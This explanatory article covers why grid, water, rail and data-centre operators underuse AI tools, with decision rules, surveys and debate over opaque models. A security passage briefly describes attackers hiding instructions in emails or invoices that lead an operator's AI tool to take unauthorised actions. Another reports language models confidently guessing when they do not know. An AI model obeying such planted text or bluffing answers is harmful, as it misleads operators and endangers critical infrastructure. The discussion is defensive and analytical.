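# Why infrastructure operators leave useful AI tools unused, and what changes their minds

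## Infrastructure operators and the AI tools they are offered

Infrastructure operators are the people and organisations that run electricity grids, water networks, railways, air traffic control and data centres. Suppliers and research groups now offer them many tools based on artificial intelligence (AI). Most of these use machine learning, in which software derives its rules from past data instead of following rules written by a programmer. The tools forecast demand, identify equipment that is about to fail, suggest ways around a disruption or adjust equipment directly. Operators leave some tools unused that would save money, energy or lives.

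Underuse means that an operator does not rely on a tool even though relying on it would give better expected results, after accounting for all its drawbacks. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with machines, call this disuse. An unused tool is not proof of underuse, because it is reasonable to decline a tool that nobody has shown to work. "Operator" can mean either the control-room operator or the operating company that employs that person, and the two often make different decisions.

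### What happens in a control room

Control-room operators watch a network that runs continuously and correct it before it leaves its safe range. On an electricity grid, much of their work is keeping the power on every transmission line below the line's limit. Above that limit, the line heats up and sags towards the ground, and protective equipment may disconnect it. Operators cannot choose which line the power takes, because it divides among all the available paths according to their electrical properties. When one line disconnects, the power it carried shifts immediately to the others. Operators therefore have to keep each line below its limit both now and if another line fails.

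Two identical power lines might run side by side from a windy coast to a city, each carrying 300 megawatts (MW) with a limit of 500 MW (the numbers are invented). If one fails, the other has to carry 600 MW, which is 100 MW over its limit. The operator therefore acts in advance, for example by paying wind farms on the coast to produce 100 MW less and a gas plant near the city to produce 100 MW more. This costs money for every hour it lasts. Changing the connections at a substation to send some of the power along another route might solve the problem almost for free, but a large grid has far more combinations of switches than anyone can try by hand.

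Control room engineers have plenty of data and good simulators, but they mostly lack software that proposes a remedy, according to *A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures* (Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, 2025). They think of a candidate action from experience, simulate it, and try another if it fails. Rail dispatchers do comparable work when a late train blocks the ones behind it, and so do air traffic controllers. Airspace capacity is limited mainly by how many aircraft controllers can monitor, so a tool that lightened their work could add capacity without adding controllers.

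The person who would use a tool rarely decides alone whether to adopt it. Managers decide whether to buy it and whether staff get time to learn it. Engineers connect it to live data, test it and keep it tuned as the network changes. Regulators limit what both may do, and suppliers decide how much customers can see of how the tool works. ERCOT, the grid operator for most of Texas, describes several of these constraints in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025): much of its data is incomplete or scattered across departments, few of its staff have training in machine learning, and security standards for the North American grid restrict its use of cloud computing, where other industries do much of their machine learning.

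### Four kinds of tool

The tools differ in what they require of the person who receives the output, and forecasts require the least. ERCOT has built one that predicts how much charge the batteries on its grid will hold, and another that predicts the demand of large flexible consumers. Both update every hour and cover the next two hours in five-minute steps, the next day in hourly steps, and the next week. The forecast averages seven machine-learning models, with another model for some kinds of extreme weather. A control-room operator can weigh such a forecast against other information and check it soon afterwards against what happened.

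Accurate weather forecasts can save a power company a lot of money. Utility Dive's *Trendline on AI in the Power Sector* covers Santee Cooper, a state-owned power and water company in South Carolina that is adopting a Google weather model. Its chief financial officer said that a one-degree error in the temperature forecast can shift demand by about 100 MW, and that emergency power to cover a shortfall can cost up to $100,000 an hour. The officer expected the new model to save millions of dollars a year, but gave that estimate at a press event with the supplier, and no measured result yet supports it.

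Some AI tools rank what a company should inspect or repair first. They are often used for trees near power lines, which cause outages and fires. Deloitte, a consultancy, estimates that investor-owned power companies in the United States spend about $10 billion a year keeping trees away from their lines. The New York Power Authority uses AI to analyse drone data for this work. Relying on a ranking is a bigger commitment than relying on a forecast, because a crew sent to one place can't be at another, but there are usually days or weeks in which someone can notice a mistake.

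A tool that recommends actions makes a specific proposal that a person must accept or reject, often within minutes. German Railway has an automatic dispatching assistant that works out new routes for trains when the timetable breaks down. There are fewer examples in electricity. Leyli-abadi and colleagues name GridOptions as the first AI-based decision-support tool in a transmission company's control room.

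With automatic control, the software acts and a person supervises. Emerald AI sells software that slows, pauses or relocates a data centre's computing work when the local power company asks for relief. In a British test, it cut an AI computing load by more than a third in under a minute. The company says it also cut a data centre's power use by 20% in simulated weather emergencies in Oregon. The power company and the data centre agree in advance on limits to the size, length and frequency of the cuts. Even so, Silicon Valley Power, a Californian utility preparing its own trial, wants full control of the breaker that can disconnect the data centre in return for a faster connection and extra capacity. Its chief operating officer told Utility Dive that this was "non-negotiable".

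### Trust, reliance and the ways a tool goes unused

Whether people act on these outputs depends partly on trust. The usual definitions come from *Trust in automation* (Lee and See, 2004), which brought together research from psychology, sociology and engineering. Lee and See define trust as an attitude, the expectation that a person or a machine will help someone reach their goals "in a situation characterized by uncertainty and vulnerability". Reliance is the behaviour of acting on a tool's output or letting the tool act. In their account, a person's beliefs about a tool lead to trust, trust contributes to an intention to rely on the tool, and the person acts on that intention only if circumstances allow.

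Operators' trust in a tool does not always match their reliance on it. Suppose a control-room operator trusts a tool that recommends ways to relieve overloaded lines. One evening a line fails and the operator has two minutes to act, but the tool needs five minutes to compute an answer, so the operator switches by hand. On the next shift, a colleague who thinks the tool is unsound follows its recommendations all night because company procedure requires it and the shift is too busy for anyone to work out alternatives. A manager who measured only trust, with a questionnaire, would wrongly expect the first operator to have relied on the tool and the second to have ignored it.

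More trust is not always better. Lee and See argue for calibrated trust, meaning trust that matches what the tool can do. Operators who trust a tool too much can rely on it when they shouldn't, while those who trust it too little can leave it unused when it would help. Raja Parasuraman and Victor Riley had already named these failures "misuse" and "disuse" in *Humans and Automation* (1997), as part of a set of four terms the field still uses.

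*Use*, in their scheme, is voluntarily switching automation on or off. *Misuse* is relying on automation when not relying on it would give better expected results. In a standard case, the navigation system of the cruise ship Royal Majesty malfunctioned, the crew did not step in, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. *Disuse* is neglecting or rejecting automation that would have helped, as when paper mill workers rejected automatic controllers and the mills lost much of the benefit. *Abuse* is the automation of a task by designers and managers without due regard for the people who must work with the result. Abuse can lead to disuse. If a designer sets an alarm to go off at the slightest deviation, operators learn to ignore it, and the fault is mostly the designer's.

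A tool may go unused because the operating company never acquires it. ERCOT lists many applications that it could build but has not, including software to speed up the calculations that find a safe and economical pattern of generation. Those calculations are so slow that ERCOT has to limit how many studies it runs in real time. ERCOT says it has been slow to adopt AI partly because the people asked to act on a tool's output cannot examine how the tool reached it.

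In other cases a company installs the tool and nobody opens it. Operators may distrust it, but Lee and See note that the effort of starting a tool may also outweigh its benefit, even for someone who trusts it.

A control-room operator may also consult the tool and overrule it. In an opinion article for Utility Dive, Sean Burri, an infrastructure engineer at the US power company Dominion Energy, describes a model that predicts power will return in 45 minutes when engineers expect 60. Because the engineers can't see the reason for the difference, they may ignore the model. Overruling a tool is harder to judge than leaving it unopened, because operators should reject bad outputs. But if they reject the good ones as well, they get no benefit from having the tool.

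The people who decide whether to buy a tool are often not the people who decide whether to use it. A successful trial may persuade a board to buy a tool that a dispatcher still won't use because it is slow to load. This also affects what adoption figures mean, since a company that says it has "deployed" AI may have staff who never open it.

### How far adoption had gone by late 2026

By 2026 nearly every large American power company was at least piloting AI somewhere in its business. In April of that year Deloitte surveyed executives from 60 investor-owned utilities. T&D World's *Deloitte* reports that all of them were piloting or deploying traditional AI, 68% generative AI (which produces text or images) and 38% agentic AI (which carries out multi-step tasks by itself). The most mature applications were inspection, equipment monitoring, early fault detection and outage management. These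 percentages include both pilots in a single district and systems in daily use across a company. Only 3% of the companies had fully integrated their planning for storms and other hazards across the business.

Other surveys are just as optimistic and need similar caution. T&D World's *AI at the Grid Edge* (2025) reports that 41% of North American utilities have "fully integrated" AI, data analytics and edge intelligence (computing done in meters and other devices out on the network). The figure covers all three together, so the share for AI alone can't be isolated. National Grid Partners, the investment arm of the utility National Grid, found that 96% of respondents regard AI as a strategic focus, with a shortage of skills as the main obstacle, according to the trade publication Enlit. A company with that focus may still use very little AI in its control rooms. Deloitte advises companies on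 adopting technology and National Grid Partners invests in it, so both have a commercial interest in the findings. S&P Global (2026), drawing on a survey by its 451 Research unit, also describes adoption across utilities and oil and gas companies as aggressive and wide-ranging, but adds that short-term returns have been inconsistent.

For the *Global Data Center Survey 2026*, Donnellan, Lawrence and colleagues (2026) at the Uptime Institute, which advises data-centre operators, asked owners and operators which operational decisions they would allow an AI system to make. They received answers from 613 respondents.

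| Decision respondents would allow | 2025 (630 answers) | 2026 (613 answers) |
|---|---|---|
| Analysing sensor data and alarms | 73% | 71% |
| Predictive maintenance | 70% | 65% |
| Writing operating procedures | 55% | 55% |
| Controlling equipment, such as cooling setpoints | 35% | 31% |
| Staffing and shifts | 21% | 24% |
| Changing the configuration of equipment | 14% | 16% |
| None of these | 6% | 9% |

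Most of the changes between the two years are small enough to be chance, but the drop from the top of the table to the bottom is too large for that. More than twice as many respondents would let AI sort alarms as would let it set a cooling temperature, even within a range fixed in advance. These answers show what respondents would permit, not what they had installed. Respondents also answered on the assumption that the system was adequately trained, which buyers of real products cannot take for granted, so willingness to use those products may well be lower. On the other hand, Donnellan and colleagues suspect that many opinions rest on reports about consumer chatbots, and expect the figures to change as operators gain experience with specialist tools.

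Electricity companies show much the same pattern. They appear to use AI commonly in planning and inspection, but much less in real-time control. *Market Insight*, from the analyst firm Verdantix, finds that adoption is accelerating in forecasting, planning and equipment monitoring but is still limited in real-time autonomous control. Wilden (2026), in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI*, reports that utilities use AI to forecast demand and prioritize maintenance, but that uneven outputs and missing audit trails are holding back wider deployment. Larson (2026), in *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden*, describes how the US Department of Energy is still paying to develop real-time AI support for grid operators.

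New York's regulator is worried about the opposite problem, that utilities may come to depend too much on AI. In September 2026, the state's Public Service Commission opened an inquiry into how utilities use AI, citing risk in "growing dependency" (Walton, 2026, *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in 'growing dependency'*). The commission ordered an inventory, so "audit" is slightly premature. Each utility must list every use of AI in its operations and disclose the policies that govern it, and the commission will compare those policies with accepted standards. The reports are due twice a year, the first within 60 days (The News International, 2026, *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use*).

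The regulators' list of dangers includes invented outputs, cyberattacks, a lack of transparency and "functional brittleness", presumably meaning that tools work until conditions change. They also acknowledged that AI had already brought some benefits to New Yorkers. They fear dependency on AI, but the same company can also underuse it. A utility can rely too heavily on an outage forecast that nobody checks while its control room ignores a sound recommendation. The commission could not tell how common either problem is in New York. Its order describes the "actual extent and scope" of AI in the state's utilities as unclear, and an inventory will show only which tools the companies have, not how often people use or overrule them.

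## Telling underuse from a sound refusal

Calling a tool underused implies that a sensible operator with the same information would have used it more. *A Framework of Automation Use* (Dzindolet, Beck and colleagues, 2001) uses as its standard an imaginary rational decision-maker who relies on an automated aid whenever doing so gives the greatest gain or the smallest loss. Underuse is relying on the aid less than that person would, and over-reliance is relying on it more.

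### A rule for relying on a tool

The standard becomes a simple rule when a tool proposes one action and the operator would have chosen another. The operator should follow the tool if

p × G > (1 − p) × L + c

Here p is the chance that the tool's advice beats the operator's own choice, G is the gain if it does, L is the loss if it does not, and c is the time, attention and other resources needed to check the advice. The left side is the operator's expected gain from following the tool, and the right side is what the operator can expect to give up.

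A tool can be right most of the time and still fail this rule, because its rare mistakes may cost far more than its successes save. Suppose a tool proposes changing the connections at a substation instead of paying power stations to adjust their output. A good proposal saves $10,000, a bad one causes $200,000 of damage, and checking each one costs $500 of an engineer's time (the numbers here and in the examples below are invented). If nine proposals in ten are good, the average gain per proposal is $9,000 and the average cost is $20,500. The tool would have to be right more than 95% of the time to be worth following.

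That calculation assumes the check never catches a mistake. If the engineer has a simulator that exposes nine in ten bad proposals before anyone acts on them, the expected cost drops to $2,500 and the same tool passes easily. A refusal that is sound without a simulator may therefore be underuse in a control room that has one.

A tool's overall accuracy is also a poor guide to p, which depends only on the cases where the tool and the operator disagree. Suppose both make the same 1,000 yes-or-no decisions. The tool gets 950 right, the operator gets 970 right, and both are wrong on 10. The tool alone is then wrong on 40 and the operator alone on 20, so they disagree on 60. The tool is right in 20 of those 60 cases, so p is one in three even though the tool is right 95% of the time. The tool would help only an operator who could recognise some of the 20 cases where it is right and they are wrong.

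To judge p, people have to compare the tool with themselves, and they often do it badly. In experiments by Dzindolet and colleagues, students looked at about 200 pictures of countryside, each for three-quarters of a second, and decided whether a soldier was hiding in it. After each answer they saw an automated detector's verdict. At the end they chose whether to be paid for their own answers or the detector's, at 50 cents for every correct answer in ten randomly chosen pictures. Gains and losses were equal and checking took no extra effort, so under the rule students should have chosen whichever had made fewer errors. Yet 81% of those who learned that the detector had done far better still chose their own answers. This was clearly underuse, although the students had little at stake and no expertise to protect. In a later experiment, fewer students made this mistake when they got feedback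 on the detector's better performance, either after every picture or at the end.

### A leak alarm that is usually wrong

The rule can also favour relying on a tool that is nearly always wrong. Suppose a water company has 100 districts, each with its own leak alarm, and follows them for 1,000 days. In any district a leak occurs on 1 day in 1,000. The alarm catches 95% of leaks and also sounds on 2% of days without one. Over 100,000 district-days, the company can expect these results:

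| | Alarm sounds | Alarm stays silent | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leak | 95 | 5 | 100 |
| No leak | 1,998 | 97,902 | 99,900 |
| Total | 2,093 | 97,907 | 100,000 |

Only 95 of the 2,093 alarms, or about 4.5%, are real. The alarm is good at telling days with a leak from days without one, but there are so many days without a leak that false alarms on 2% of them greatly outnumber the leaks.

Answering every alarm still saves money if a crew visit costs $2,000 and a missed leak costs $1 million. Each visit has a 4.5% chance of saving $1 million, which is worth about $45,000. A false alarm costs nothing beyond the visit, so L is zero and c is $2,000. Over the whole period, the company spends about $4.2 million on visits and avoids $95 million of damage. The visits would lose money only if a missed leak cost less than about $44,000, for example because residents usually reported leaks before they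 did much damage.

People who hear that an alarm "catches 95% of leaks" may assume that 95% of alarms are real. Psychologists call this mistake base-rate neglect, because people who make it overlook how rare leaks are. Doctors make it too, as von Felten, Schöning and colleagues (2025) explain in *Biased Minds Meet Biased AI*. If 1% of the women screened have breast cancer, and the test detects 80% of cancers and correctly clears 90% of healthy women, only about 7% of those who test positive have cancer. Doctors have mistakenly answered 80%. People are less likely to make this mistake when they see counts of cases, like those in the table, instead of percentages.

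A crew that expects most alarms to be real will soon be disappointed. Crews find a leak on average once in 22 visits, so a crew has about a 40% chance of finding none in its first 20. Each visit takes an hour or two, and when the crew does find a leak, nobody sees the damage it prevented. The crew therefore comes to believe that the alarm is useless, although the company's accounts would show the opposite. Researchers call this the "cry wolf" effect. Dzindolet and colleagues report that the effect was smaller when people were told how trustworthy an alarm really was.

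The effect is sometimes reasonable, because false alarms also distract people from other work. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with eight other agencies for operators of industrial control systems, warns that this distraction can lead to further human error. In a busy control room, answering an alarm may therefore cost far more than the price of a visit, and ignoring some alarms may be sensible. For the water company, c would have to be more than twenty times higher before ignoring alarms made sense.

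The company might do better with a less sensitive alarm. Suppose engineers set it to catch 85% of leaks and sound on only 0.5% of leak-free days, so that about 15% of alarms are real. If crews answered every alarm at either setting, the change would be a mistake, because it would save $3 million in visits but let through ten more leaks costing $10 million. But if crews answer only 80% of alarms at the more sensitive setting and all of them at the less sensitive one, they find 76 leaks with the first and 85 with the second. Dzindolet and colleagues cite a 1985 mathematical analysis by Robert Sorkin and David Woods, which likewise concluded that the best setting for the alarm alone is not always the best for the alarm and the person together.

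### Judging a decision by what was known

About 21 in 22 of these leak alarms are false, so an operator who ignores one will usually find that nothing was wrong. Ignoring it is still a bad decision, because the operator cannot know which alarms are real and the expected loss from ignoring one is far greater than the cost of a visit. For the same reason, sending a crew is a good decision even when the crew finds no leak.

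The same reasoning applies to companies that decline a tool. A supplier might offer a railway a dispatching tool with no evidence except a demonstration on another network. The railway declines, and two years later a neighbouring railway reports excellent results with it. The refusal was sound when the railway made it, even though it turned out badly. It would have been much harder to defend if the neighbour's results had already been public and the railway had not looked for them.

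Much research doesn't distinguish underuse from sound refusal. It usually defines appropriate reliance as accepting an AI system's advice when it is correct and rejecting it when it is wrong, which nobody can do reliably without already knowing the answer. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) argue in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance* for judging people against the best result a rational person could expect from the same information. Their standard also accounts for the size of a mistake, so rejecting good advice matters little when the operator's own choice was nearly as likely to be right, and a great deal when it was much less likely to be.

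Operators still have too little evidence to estimate p for some tools. In *Engineering Trustworthy Agentic AI for Critical Systems*, Al-Refai, Shahbaz and colleagues (2026) surveyed agentic AI in power systems and three other engineering fields. They found no safety guarantees that hold when conditions change or someone attacks the system, and no standard way to evaluate whether an agent deserves trust. An agent's early errors can also build up over many steps, and some of its actions cannot be undone. A grid company's refusal to let such an agent operate its circuit breakers is sound on this evidence, even if the agent would have performed perfectly.

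### When waiting is best

The rule compares using a tool with not using it, but an operator can often wait and find out more. Suppose a water company can sign a contract, which it can't cancel, to use a pump-scheduling tool until the end of the year. The tool will save $500,000 over the full year if it suits the company's network and waste $600,000 if it doesn't. The company's engineers estimate a 60% chance that it suits the network. Signing now has an expected value of $60,000, so under the rule the company should sign.

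The company could instead spend $30,000 on three months of shadow running, in which the tool processes live data but nobody acts on its output. Assuming the trial shows clearly whether the tool works, the company signs only if it does, and then collects nine months of savings, worth $375,000. At a 60% chance of success, the expected value is $225,000, or $195,000 after paying for the trial. That is more than three times the value of signing at once, because the company avoids the contract if the tool doesn't work.

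Waiting loses its advantage if the evidence takes too long to arrive. A nine-month trial would leave only three months of savings, and its expected value of $45,000 would be lower than that of signing immediately. Waiting is also pointless if no likely result would change the decision, and it is worth less when the company can drop the tool at any time, because the company can then learn by using the tool. A company that says it is waiting for evidence should be able to say who is collecting it and when it will arrive. If it can't, it has refused the tool without saying so, and that refusal has to pass the same test as any other.

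### Over-reliance and loss of skill

Some operators have evidence that a tool works but refuse it because of how it might affect the people using it. For example, they worry that staff will stop checking for themselves once a machine has given them an answer. In December 1995, the crew of an American Airlines jet approaching Cali in Colombia typed part of a navigation beacon's code and chose the first match on the computer's list. The match was a beacon at Bogotá, behind them, and the aircraft turned towards it and crashed into a mountain.

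Dzindolet and colleagues found a milder version of this with the hidden soldiers. In another experiment, the students saw the detector's verdict before giving their own answer. Their error rate was 27% when the detector was wrong and 13% when it was right, which the researchers took as a sign that over-reliance was the bigger problem. The timing of the verdict thus seemed to matter, with students over-relying on the detector when they saw its verdict first and underusing it when they saw the verdict afterwards. But the two experiments measured different things. One counted errors on individual pictures, and the other asked students whose answers they wanted to be paid for.

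The risk of over-reliance is a reason to use a tool carefully, but it does not by itself justify refusing it. An operator who copied every output would make exactly the tool's mistakes, so if those did less total harm than the operator's own, even complete over-reliance would be better than refusal. The exception is a tool that does well on ordinary days but fails badly in rare conditions that an attentive person would have noticed, and a grid operator has good reason to fear those conditions. Staffing can reduce over-reliance, though. Dzindolet and colleagues cite an experiment in which people over-relied on an automated monitor when they also had two manual tasks, but not when monitoring was their only task.

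Loss of skill is a slower problem. CISA warns that operators who depend on AI may lose the ability to run equipment safely without it. The best direct evidence comes from medicine, where doctors use AI during colonoscopies to help them spot adenomas, growths that can become cancerous. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, found only one study that measured the effect on doctors' unaided work. In that study, 19 experienced doctors at four Polish centres found adenomas in 28.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI in the three months before the tool arrived, and in 22.4% of those they did without it in the three months afterwards. The study only compared two periods, so a change in the patients could explain some of the decline.

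The benefit when the tool is on may outweigh this loss. *Improvement in adenoma detection rate by artificial intelligence-assisted colonoscopy* reports a Danish trial with 795 patients at four centres. Doctors found adenomas in 59.1% of patients with AI and 46.6% without it, a gain of 12.5 percentage points. If this gain and the Polish loss of 6 points applied in the same hospital, the tool would raise detection overall as long as doctors used it in more than about a third of procedures. This is a rough guide, because the two studies covered different patients. The gain may also be smaller in everyday practice. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* notes that recent studies outside trials have cast doubt on whether the tools help.

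Infrastructure operators can't rely on an average of this kind, because a cyberattack or a storm can take their tool away and make the network harder to run at the same time. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI*, adds that an AI supplier could go out of business overnight. Lee, who runs Dragos, a company that sells security for industrial systems, advises operators to keep the ability to work without AI. They can do that by scheduling regular shifts without the tool, and can count the lost savings as part of its cost. Refusing the tool would also preserve that ability, but the operator would lose the benefit on every shift instead of a few.

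### Models that guess and new routes for attackers

Language models, the technology behind chatbots, often answer questions when they do not know the answer. Artificial Analysis (2025), a firm that tests AI models, attributes this partly to tests that reward correct answers but do not penalise wrong ones, which encourages developers to train models that always attempt an answer. The firm's own 6,000-question test penalises guessing and measures how often a model guesses when it fails to give the correct answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026) puts that rate at 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra, one of the strongest models available.

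The 59% is a share of the questions the model failed to answer correctly, not of all its answers. At that rate, a model that answered 80 out of 100 questions correctly would give about 12 wrong answers and decline to answer 8 questions. For a control-room operator, 12 confident mistakes in 100 could be far too many, especially if they look exactly like the correct answers. CISA adds that developers usually build some randomness into language models, so the same question can produce different answers. An operator has good reason to refuse to take switching instructions from such a model.

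Those grounds don't apply to all AI tools. According to CISA, the tools that work close to physical equipment are typically predictive models trained on sensor data, and companies mostly use language models in their business systems. A demand forecast can be wrong, but it doesn't invent a regulation or a part number. Language models also differ widely and change quickly. In October 2026, *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* reported a guessing rate of 4% for Google's Gemini 4 Argon, as measured by Artificial Analysis. A month earlier, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that OpenAI had cut the rate from 92% to 51% between one model and its successor. A company that rejected a language model a year ago because it guessed too much should test a current one before refusing again.

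Security gives operators another reason to hesitate. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks*, reports that since September Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has seen many more attacks by people using AI. The FBI's public warning of 5 December, *Cyber Actors Use Super Intelligence to Automate Attacks Against US Government* (2026), describes campaigns against several critical infrastructure sectors since at least October. An operator's own AI tool can give such attackers a way in. If the tool reads emails or supplier invoices, an attacker can hide instructions in them that cause it to take unauthorised actions. CISA also points out that training a tool may require collecting operational data in one place, and that someone who stole the data could use it to plan a more precise attack.

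Refusing AI tools closes the routes those tools would open to attackers, but it doesn't stop attackers from using AI themselves. The NCSC found that attackers were exploiting well-known weaknesses, and that ordinary good security practice would have prevented nearly everything it had seen. In *Cyber chief*, a news release from November 2026, the NCSC expects AI-powered attacks on British critical infrastructure within two years and blames long-standing weaknesses for the exposure. A water company that declines an AI leak detector but never changes its old passwords gains very little safety.

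The danger from hidden instructions also depends on what the tool is allowed to do. The FBI advises companies to build any system that reads untrusted outside information so that it cannot change settings or make payments without human approval. A forecasting tool that reads only the company's own sensors and cannot operate anything gives an attacker much less opportunity than an agent that reads email and controls pumps. The company still has to protect the sensors and the model, but it has no reason to treat the two tools alike.

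Refusal can even make a company less secure. The FBI says that AI-driven attacks move much faster than human ones and advises companies to let systems disable stolen passwords and isolate infected machines automatically, with people reviewing the action afterwards. A company that insists on human approval for each of these steps may lose control of its network while it waits. This supports using simple automatic responses, which need no AI. It is a weaker argument for AI systems that defend a network by themselves, since David Chismon of the NCSC has warned that these are not yet mature enough to rely on.

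### Measuring appropriate reliance

To judge whether people rely on a tool appropriately, researchers have to know what those people would have done without it. If a tool recommends closing a valve and an operator who already favoured closing it does so, nobody can tell whether the tool influenced the decision. In most recent experiments, participants therefore give a first answer, see the AI system's advice and can then change their answer. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 experiments and found that 20 used this kind of procedure.

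Researchers can use the first answers to calculate two rates. Relative AI reliance is how often people who start out wrong switch to the right answer when the AI system gives it, and a low rate indicates underuse. Relative self-reliance is how often people who start out right keep their answer when the AI system is wrong, and a low rate indicates over-reliance. Von Felten and colleagues used both rates in an experiment where 46 people diagnosed fictitious patients with a cold, influenza or dengue fever. People became worse at telling good advice from bad when the researchers had trained the AI system on data with too many dengue cases.

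Both rates depend on whether the advice turned out to be correct, so they can't separate a bad decision from bad luck. Guo and colleagues instead measure how often a person follows the AI system when the two disagree, and compare this with how often a rational person would. They then divide the person's losses into those from following the system too often or too rarely overall and those from following it in the wrong cases.

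Two hypothetical operators show why the division matters. Each disagrees with a tool on 100 yes-or-no decisions, and the tool is right in 60 of them. Someone who read all the available information perfectly would follow the tool in those 60 cases and get all 100 decisions right. The first operator also follows it 60 times, but picks the cases at random and gets about 52 right. The second follows it only 30 times, always when it is right, and gets 70 right, which is much better despite underusing the tool. A manager who looked only at how often each operator accepted the tool's advice would wrongly rate the first one higher. The first operator needs help telling good advice from bad, while the second needs to accept more of the good advice.

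*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes how some researchers avoid these difficulties by asking only whether people make better decisions with the AI system than without it. Operating companies care most about this result, but it doesn't show what to fix. The usual measures can also conflict. Guo and colleagues note that people with AI advice often do worse than the AI system alone, which suggests underuse, but in the same experiments they lose most by accepting bad advice, which suggests over-reliance.

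None of these methods has yet produced much evidence about control rooms. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, the participants were novices, and many of the tasks were unrelated to their expertise. An experienced grid operator has more knowledge with which to judge a tool's advice than an online volunteer does, and more to lose from a mistake.

Underuse is harder to observe than over-reliance, partly because it rarely causes an event that anyone investigates. If a ship runs aground because its crew followed a faulty navigation system, investigators can recover the system's output and show how the crew used it. But when a control-room operator ignores a tool's cheap option for relieving an overloaded line and pays power stations to adjust their output instead, the power stays on and the bill looks like a normal cost of running the grid. Recognising the loss requires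 knowing what the tool proposed and working out what would have happened if the operator had accepted it, and there is no proposal to examine if the company never bought the tool.

Researchers have also studied underuse less than overuse. Of the 22 experiments in the review by Raees and Papangelis, 13 reported a specific measure of over-reliance and 8 reported one of under-reliance. Experiments usually show people the advice, and Guo and colleagues assume in their definition that the person consults it before deciding. That definition excludes tools that nobody opens, although leaving a tool unopened may be the most complete form of underuse. Ignored alarms are easier to study, because a water company can compare its alarm log with its repair records and count the leaks its crews could have found earlier.

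## Whether a tool that cannot be inspected should be refused

ERCOT gives opacity as one reason it has been slow to adopt AI, and some people who write about the grid think opacity alone justifies refusing a tool. A tool is opaque if the person asked to act on its output cannot examine how the tool reached it. The same tool can therefore be opaque to a control-room operator but clear to the engineer who built it.

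### Three kinds of opacity

Operators may be unable to inspect a tool for different reasons, and each needs a different remedy. Suppose a water company's tool recommends closing a valve, and the operator wants to know why. The supplier may keep the workings secret. Or the supplier may hand over everything, but the model consists of millions of numbers that nobody can follow. Or the operator may ask a month later, when nobody has kept the sensor readings and the supplier has updated the software.

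Secrecy is a commercial choice, so a customer can negotiate over it. A supplier that won't show its workings to customers may still show them to an independent examiner, who can tell customers what they need to know. The best time to ask for this is before signing the contract. Writing about EU law in *Who is responsible when the AI is wrong?*, Piernot warns that the organisation that must explain a decision often doesn't hold the evidence it needs. An operating company is in that position if only its supplier keeps the logs.

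A company can also fix missing records, but only from the day it starts keeping them. One expert quoted by Wilden in October 2026 said that most utilities could not work out afterwards what information an AI system had used, what it had done or why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey result. In an opinion article for Utility Dive, Eric Swidey makes a similar claim about tools that sort security alerts. Such a tool might receive 10,000 alerts a day and pass 500 to human analysts. He thinks most utilities could not explain to an auditor why the tool dismissed the other 9,500, and by the time the auditor asks, the supplier may have retrained the model three times. His company sells AI decision-making frameworks to regulated businesses, so it would profit if utilities took this worry seriously.

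A useful audit trail records the tool's inputs and outputs, their times, and the exact version and settings of the software, in a form that nobody can alter later. Dvorackova (2026), in *The Preservation Gap in the AI Stack*, explains that an AI system's behaviour depends on data, configurations and policies, as well as on models that may not give the same output twice. With a good enough record, engineers can rerun a decision and change one input at a time to see which ones mattered. They may still not understand the model, because a full record of a large neural network's calculations would contain millions of multiplications, too many for anyone to read.

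Opacity is hardest to fix when it comes from a tool's complexity. An operator can avoid it by choosing a simpler tool, such as a list of rules, but that may be less accurate. Researchers disagree about how readable complex tools are. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* (2026) reports that Nick Cammarata of Goodfire, a company that studies the insides of AI models, now thinks people can read most of a model's neurons, the units that do its calculations. Cammarata had earlier helped develop the theory that they are a tangle. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind disputes the new claim. Even if Cammarata is right, a control-room operator with five minutes to relieve an overloaded line can't read thousands of neurons. Engineers would have to read them in advance and tell the operator what they found.

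### The argument for refusal

In *Why not let AI operate the power grid?* (Energy Central, February 2026), Tom Alrich, who writes about security rules for the North American grid, argues against letting AI agents control it. He thinks people can accept a risky technology if they can assess the risk beforehand and count on the supplier to fix serious faults. In his view, language models meet neither condition because they are too complex for anyone to audit or to repair with certainty. For example, he says nobody could be sure that an agent able to disconnect a line in an emergency would never act on a false emergency, "yet the grid needs 100% certainty". He contrasts language models with older expert systems, which consist of if-then rules that people can read.

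Knuckey (2026) writes in *AI Has to be Reliable Before We Trust it with our Grid* that when an AI system suggests an action, "operators must see the chain of reasoning" and be able to trace it back to the source documents. The column draws mainly on interviews with people at GlobalLogic and Hitachi Energy, which sell technology to power companies.

Spelled out in full, the argument for refusal has four steps:

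1. Whoever answers for an outcome must be able to judge advice before acting on it.
2. Judging advice requires seeing how the tool produced it.
3. This tool does not let the operator see that.
4. So the operator should refuse the tool.

Alrich does not object to a grid worker following a language model's advice, as long as the worker does not follow it blindly. This position assumes that a competent person can judge the advice without seeing how the model produced it, which contradicts step 2.

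Knuckey describes a demonstration that shows why seeing a tool's reasons can help. An operator told an AI system for a substation to open a disconnector, a switch that isolates equipment. The system refused because someone had to open a circuit breaker first. An operator can check that reason against the written procedure in seconds, without understanding the software that found it, because it refers to a rule the operator already knows.

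### Judging each recommendation or judging the tool

It seems reasonable that people who are responsible for an outcome should be able to judge the advice behind it. They can either judge each recommendation as it arrives or judge in advance whether the tool is good enough for a particular job.

Grid operators already rely on equipment that acts without anyone approving each action. When a fault occurs, protective equipment disconnects the line in a fraction of a second, without approval from the control room. Engineers chose the settings and tested the equipment beforehand. If someone responsible had to judge every action separately, operators would have to give up this protection too.

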